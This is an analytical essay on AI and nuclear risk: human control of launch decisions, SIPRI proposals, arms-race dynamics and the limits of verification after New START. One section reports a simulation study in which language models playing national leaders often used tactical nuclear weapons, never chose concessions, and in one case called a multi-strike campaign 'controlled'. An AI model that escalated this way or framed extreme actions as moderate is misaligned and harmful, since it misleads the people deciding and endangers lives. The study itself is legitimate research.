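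The October report, which Su and Chernavskikh also worked on, focuses on what control means. Governments use "human in the loop", "human on the loop" (usually a person who supervises and can step in) and "meaningful human control" without agreed definitions. Russia rejects any discussion of degrees of human involvement, at least for conventional weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy, the United States promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, but its rules for conventional autonomous weapons require only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The difference matters because a conventional attack can start a nuclear crisis.

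Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable early goal. The ban might have to include any vehicle that can carry both nuclear and conventional warheads, since a state could otherwise evade it by calling its system conventional. Such a ban would cover a weapon like Poseidon, which Smith's line leaves out.

SIPRI's proposals thus became broader between 2019 and 2025, but mostly less binding. The March paper treats voluntary confidence-building measures as the most feasible route, which formal agreements might follow. That seems realistic given the votes above, but it also means the parts of the problem SIPRI considers most neglected would get the weakest rules, at least at first.

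Smith drew his red line three months after the March paper, which SIPRI published while he was director. He left out the paper's main point, that a red line covering only the final decision is too narrow. An interview leaves little room for such distinctions, though, and his question about a future Petrov concerns the warning stage. A rule that protected people in Petrov's position would also have to cover the warning system, which would bring it much closer to what SIPRI's researchers want.

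### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave when they make the launch decision themselves. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in all. The seven scenarios included a quarrel over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

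On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only verbal descriptions of the options, with no numbers to rank them. Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

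Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Claude never started one, and Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

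In the result closest to Smith's concern about time, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. A deadline in a game also differs from a short warning time because the model is told many turns ahead when the game will end.

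One of the two accidents is also relevant to the president with the approve button. Near the end of a game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes and described it as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". The accident then turned the campaign into all-out war. A hurried leader who read that description might well have thought the campaign was moderate.

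Payne's study is a weak forecast of how a nuclear war would start, because no state is known to give a language model the role of a national leader, and the October report mentions a general belief that no autonomous nuclear system is yet in operation. The study also included only twenty-one games. Every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged risk-taking, and no human players faced the same scenarios for comparison. Payne does cite an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested, and they may behave differently.

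The reply is weaker when models act as advisers. The March paper reports that in 2024 the Chinese military adapted a public language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis and decision support. Payne's study gives a reason to test such tools before a crisis, especially for whether they ever recommend backing down. An adviser that never recommends a concession narrows the leader's choice, even if a human still makes the launch decision, as Smith wants.

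### Is the red line worth drawing?

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state who worked on nonproliferation, considers autonomous launch unlikely. The record mostly supports him, since even the Soviet Union kept a crew in Perimetr and no government openly argues for removing people from the decision. But a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might be tempted to automate launch. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that an automated nuclear threat may be more credible because humans have less control over it.

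If Ford is right, governments would give up almost nothing by accepting Smith's line, but the line by itself would prevent few of the wars he is worried about. That is a reason to write it down now. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, argues for firmer commitments, but the 2026 conference showed how hard these will be to get. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states quarrelled over much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

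A firmer promise on AI would need to list the actions that only a person may perform, from confirming an attack to sending the launch order, and specify what independent evidence that person must see first. Governments could publish both without revealing how their warning systems work, and the General Assembly has already asked them to publish their policies.

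## An arms race that warhead counts do not capture

A promise to keep humans in charge of a launch does not limit what rival states build. In the 2025 Yearbook, Smith expects them to compete over technology in cyberspace, outer space and the oceans. He therefore thinks the coming arms race "may be more qualitative rather than quantitative", with even less certainty about who is ahead than in the last one. The largely numerical formulas of past arms control would no longer be enough.

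States are competing over the quality of their nuclear arsenals as well as the number of warheads. Smith told DW that the most worrying thing about today's arsenals was the end of the long decline in warheads. The world total fell from about 64,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,240 at the start of 2025, but the stockpiles available for military use have begun to grow. China and India together added an estimated 108 warheads in a year.

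Quality mattered in the cold war too, and counting submarines would not have revealed America's advantage. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, gave this example in a podcast interview that he and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, did with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

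### What a treaty can count

New START, which the United States and Russia agreed to in 2010, limited weapons that could be counted. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each government could monitor the other through satellite images of silos and submarines under construction, exchanges of data, and inspections of bases. If one side had dug 50 extra silos, the other would very probably have noticed.

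Suppose a treaty instead banned any software that could find more than half of a rival's truck-mounted missiles. Satellites could not measure that percentage. Inspectors would find a room of ordinary computers, and the owner could load different code after they left. An update could raise the figure from 40% to 80% overnight without anyone building a missile. Even the owner would be unsure of the figure, because the software would have been tested only in peacetime, when the missile crews were not trying their hardest to hide.

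### Finding submarines and stopping missiles

Smith gives more space to quantum technology and missile defence than to AI. He worries that quantum sensors could make submarines easier to find. These sensors use the behaviour of atoms to measure very faint effects, such as the slight disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. If a navy could do this across a whole ocean, missiles that everyone expected to survive a first strike might not. Smith says it is too early to be sure of the technology's full impact.

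Missile defence would instead destroy the missiles that the victim of an attack managed to fire back. President Reagan proposed a national shield in 1983, though Smith considers it a pipe dream at the time. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration valued missile defence mainly against small attacks from countries such as Iran and North Korea, and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China. In January 2025 the second Trump administration ordered a shield against "any foreign aerial attack", a project now called Golden Dome. Smith objects that a working shield would let its owner attack without fearing retaliation. Rivals can anticipate this and invest in ways around the shield, so the project can speed up an arms race before anyone knows whether it works.

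Smith describes the danger of AI as one of hurried decisions and accidents. The argument that AI will find submarines or shoot down missiles comes from SIPRI's researchers and others, not from him.

In SIPRI's June 2025 study, Chernavskikh and Palayer focus on counterforce, meaning attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. They expect greater autonomy to improve conventional systems that can locate and strike submarines, mobile missiles and the command posts needed for retaliation. A government that feared losing them might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis, while one with better systems might be more willing to attack.

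Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours how such a search might work at sea. Software would combine sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake on the surface. Each signal could be too faint to trust alone, but the software could look for places where several coincide. On land, it could learn to recognise mobile launchers from pictures, many of them public because China parades its launchers through Beijing. Narrowing down a launcher's location would help even without the exact spot, because in most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where the launcher might be, and a smaller area takes fewer warheads.

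The effects of these technologies also combine. Suppose a hypothetical small nuclear power has 100 warheads that can reach its enemy. A first strike destroys 90 of them and missile defence stops eight of the remaining ten, so two get through. With 1,500 warheads and the same percentages, 30 would get through, and probably more, because the defence would struggle against a larger salvo. Chernavskikh and Palayer likewise expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, and see more danger for smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan.

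### What rivals believe

Boulanin and colleagues thought that fear of a rival's future AI could do harm before anyone deploys the technology. Even investments unrelated to nuclear weapons can cause this fear, and secrecy makes it hard to calm. A government accused of building secret silos can invite inspectors to the site, but it has no comparable way to prove that it lacks a good tracking program.

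China may be an example. Chernavskikh and Palayer think one reason for its nuclear build-up is probably concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become increasingly autonomous. This is an inference about Chinese motives, and AI is only part of the concern. If they are right, the qualitative arms race is adding to the number of warheads SIPRI counts, but the count alone does not show much about that cause.

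A rival may also worry too little. Winter-Levy points out that other countries might not notice if the United States began using AI to process intelligence. They would then see no need to build decoys or change their patrols until their forces were already exposed.

In the 2020 report's more hopeful case, AI helps the weaker side. Underwater sensors could have this effect, because they might help a country protect its own submarines more than they help an attacker find them. An attacker would need sensors across vast stretches of ocean, including hostile waters, while Russia and China could use them to guard submarines that generally stay closer to home.

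### Would AI end deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think it probably would not. Smith never says that it would, so their argument challenges the fears about counterforce more than it challenges his chapter. They explain that an attacker would have to destroy practically all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, paralyse its command system, or build a defence good enough to stop any retaliation.

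Submarines are the hardest target. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The hiding side can also jam sensors or play submarine recordings in a different location. On land, it can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and move the real ones faster, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

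Missile defence has to detect, track and destroy perhaps hundreds of missiles in less than half an hour, and decoys cost much less than interceptors. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. No state can rehearse a full attack against the real targets.

The "practically all" standard is demanding. If the victim has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of locating each one, the attacker will find all ten about 60% of the time. If the victim also has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding each, the chance of finding everything falls to about 22%. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so even one miss could be disastrous. The assumption of independence favours the victim,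 however, because a breakthrough in detection might expose the whole fleet at once. A good countermeasure might likewise hide all of it.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani add their own caveats. They find cyberattacks on command systems the hardest danger to assess, and they accept that very fast progress in AI could leave a rival exposed before it could adapt. The second caveat is more important now because AI has advanced quickly since they recorded the interview in November 2025.

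Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the obstacles to finding submarines and intercepting missiles are mainly financial. If AI did most of the engineering, a country with a large lead in AI could afford dense networks of radar satellites and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors. In Pimpale's illustration, the attacker has the advantage when it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but the defender has it if the interceptor's cost falls to $100,000.

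That would be a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and the other side could still add cheap decoys. The figures therefore do not show that a reliable shield is coming.

Pimpale is more convincing about what happens in the meantime. States that believe their deterrent is in danger will have reasons to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning, even if they are wrong. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think that AI could set off arms races and encourage riskier postures even if deterrence survives. Both sides of this dispute therefore largely support Smith on the arms race.

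### Remedies and what anyone can verify

Smith does not expect small and medium-sized countries to bring about deep cuts by themselves, because those require an agreement between China, Russia and the United States. He calls the geometry of a balanced three-way deal "fiendish". The United States would not want Russia and China together to outweigh it, and neither of them would accept being much weaker than the United States. The closest precedent he can find is the 1922 treaty that limited the tonnage of the major navies' largest warships, but it is an awkward model because it relied on the kind of numerical formula he thinks no longer suffices.

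Smith suggests taking President Trump's stated wish for nuclear reductions seriously, in case it is genuine. He also wants more diplomats to train in arms control and the public to understand nuclear risks again, since younger generations have grown up with less reason to worry about them. This could prepare the way for small steps, such as hotlines and no-first-use agreements. AI appears in his proposals only as a way to monitor compliance, whereas the four measures that Boulanin and colleagues recommended in 2020 deal with it directly.

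| Measure | Who proposes it | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Public information and training for diplomats | Smith | Nothing needs checking |
| Awareness of AI risks among officials, industry and civil society | Boulanin and colleagues | Nothing needs checking |
| Hotlines | Smith | Whether someone answers |
| Transparency | Both | Only what the other side chooses to show |
| No first use | Smith | Some preparations, but not intentions |
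| Nuclear-weapon-free zones | Smith | Whether weapons are present, with inspections |
| Joint work on AI's risks and its uses in arms control | Boulanin and colleagues | Depends on the project |
| Concrete limits on AI in nuclear forces | Boulanin and colleagues | Very little |

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, sees little hope for the last row. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls any agreement to limit military AI "fundamentally unverifiable". Past treaties covered weapons that were generally visible to satellites, whereas developers write AI software in private, mostly for civilian purposes. Inspections would help little, because inspectors would need to see the code a computer is actually running, and a determined cheat could disguise the code's purpose. A state would also have to give up useful technology in exchange for a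 promise it could not check.

Lin recommends instead that states restrain themselves by preferring uses of AI where mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known right answer, and the rest of the system still works if the AI fails. Predicting when a missile part will wear out meets most of these tests, but recommending a course of action in a war meets few. This is sensible advice for preventing accidents with a country's own software, but it does not address a rival's program for finding submarines.

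Lin's objection is strongest against limits on the software itself. It barely applies to hotlines or training, and it would be too strict a test for a no-first-use pledge, which a government could also abandon without warning. A state can make that pledge more believable by storing its warheads away from its missiles, because other states have some chance of observing the separation.

Governments could also limit the equipment that the software needs. Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Satellites and interceptors are at least countable. The United States and the Soviet Union also limited missile defences by a treaty, which lasted until Washington withdrew in 2002. But radar satellites have civilian uses, better software can extract more from the same number of satellites, and a country in the lead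 has little reason to sign.

Both Smith and SIPRI's researchers propose using AI to monitor compliance, but this carries a risk that neither he nor the 2020 summary spells out. A program that counts mobile launchers in satellite images for a treaty could also help to target them. The main difference is that an inspector can work with images from last month, while an attacker needs to know where the launchers are now. States could agree to use only delayed images for monitoring, but they could not easily stop each other from running the same software on fresh ones.

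### After New START

Writing in 2025, Smith saw no sign of negotiations to renew or replace New START. President Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the numerical limits, and Trump had long considered the treaty one-sided. The treaty expired in February 2026. In the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but saw little agreement on what should follow.

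According to Mamrov's *Гатилов* (2026), a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. In it, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, blames Washington for the treaty's end and says the United States is ready to put stored warheads back into service quickly. By August the two governments were holding no talks, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. These accounts rely heavily on Russian officials, who have an interest in blaming the United States.

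In the 2026 Yearbook, Smith's successor at SIPRI, Karim Haggag, calls preserving strategic stability "the defining challenge for managing great power competition". Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, argues that the loss of inspections and data exchanges matters as well as the loss of limits, because governments will gradually know less about each other's arsenals and plan for the worst. Britain and France have also said that they will publish less about their own arsenals. Warhead counts are therefore becoming less reliable, and Smith had already warned that counting warheads would not be enough.

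Haggag supports Smith's point about quality mostly with examples other than AI. Accurate long-range conventional missiles can now threaten nuclear forces, and Ukraine has used drones to attack strategic bombers deep inside Russia. A treaty that counted only nuclear warheads would cover neither. Haggag also asks whether new technologies could provide new ways to verify an agreement, but leaves the question to future research.

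US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for multilateral talks when the treaty expired. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported that the Kremlin was still saying in late September that talks should have started "yesterday". In November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, but that principle does not limit how many weapons each may build or what software may guide them.
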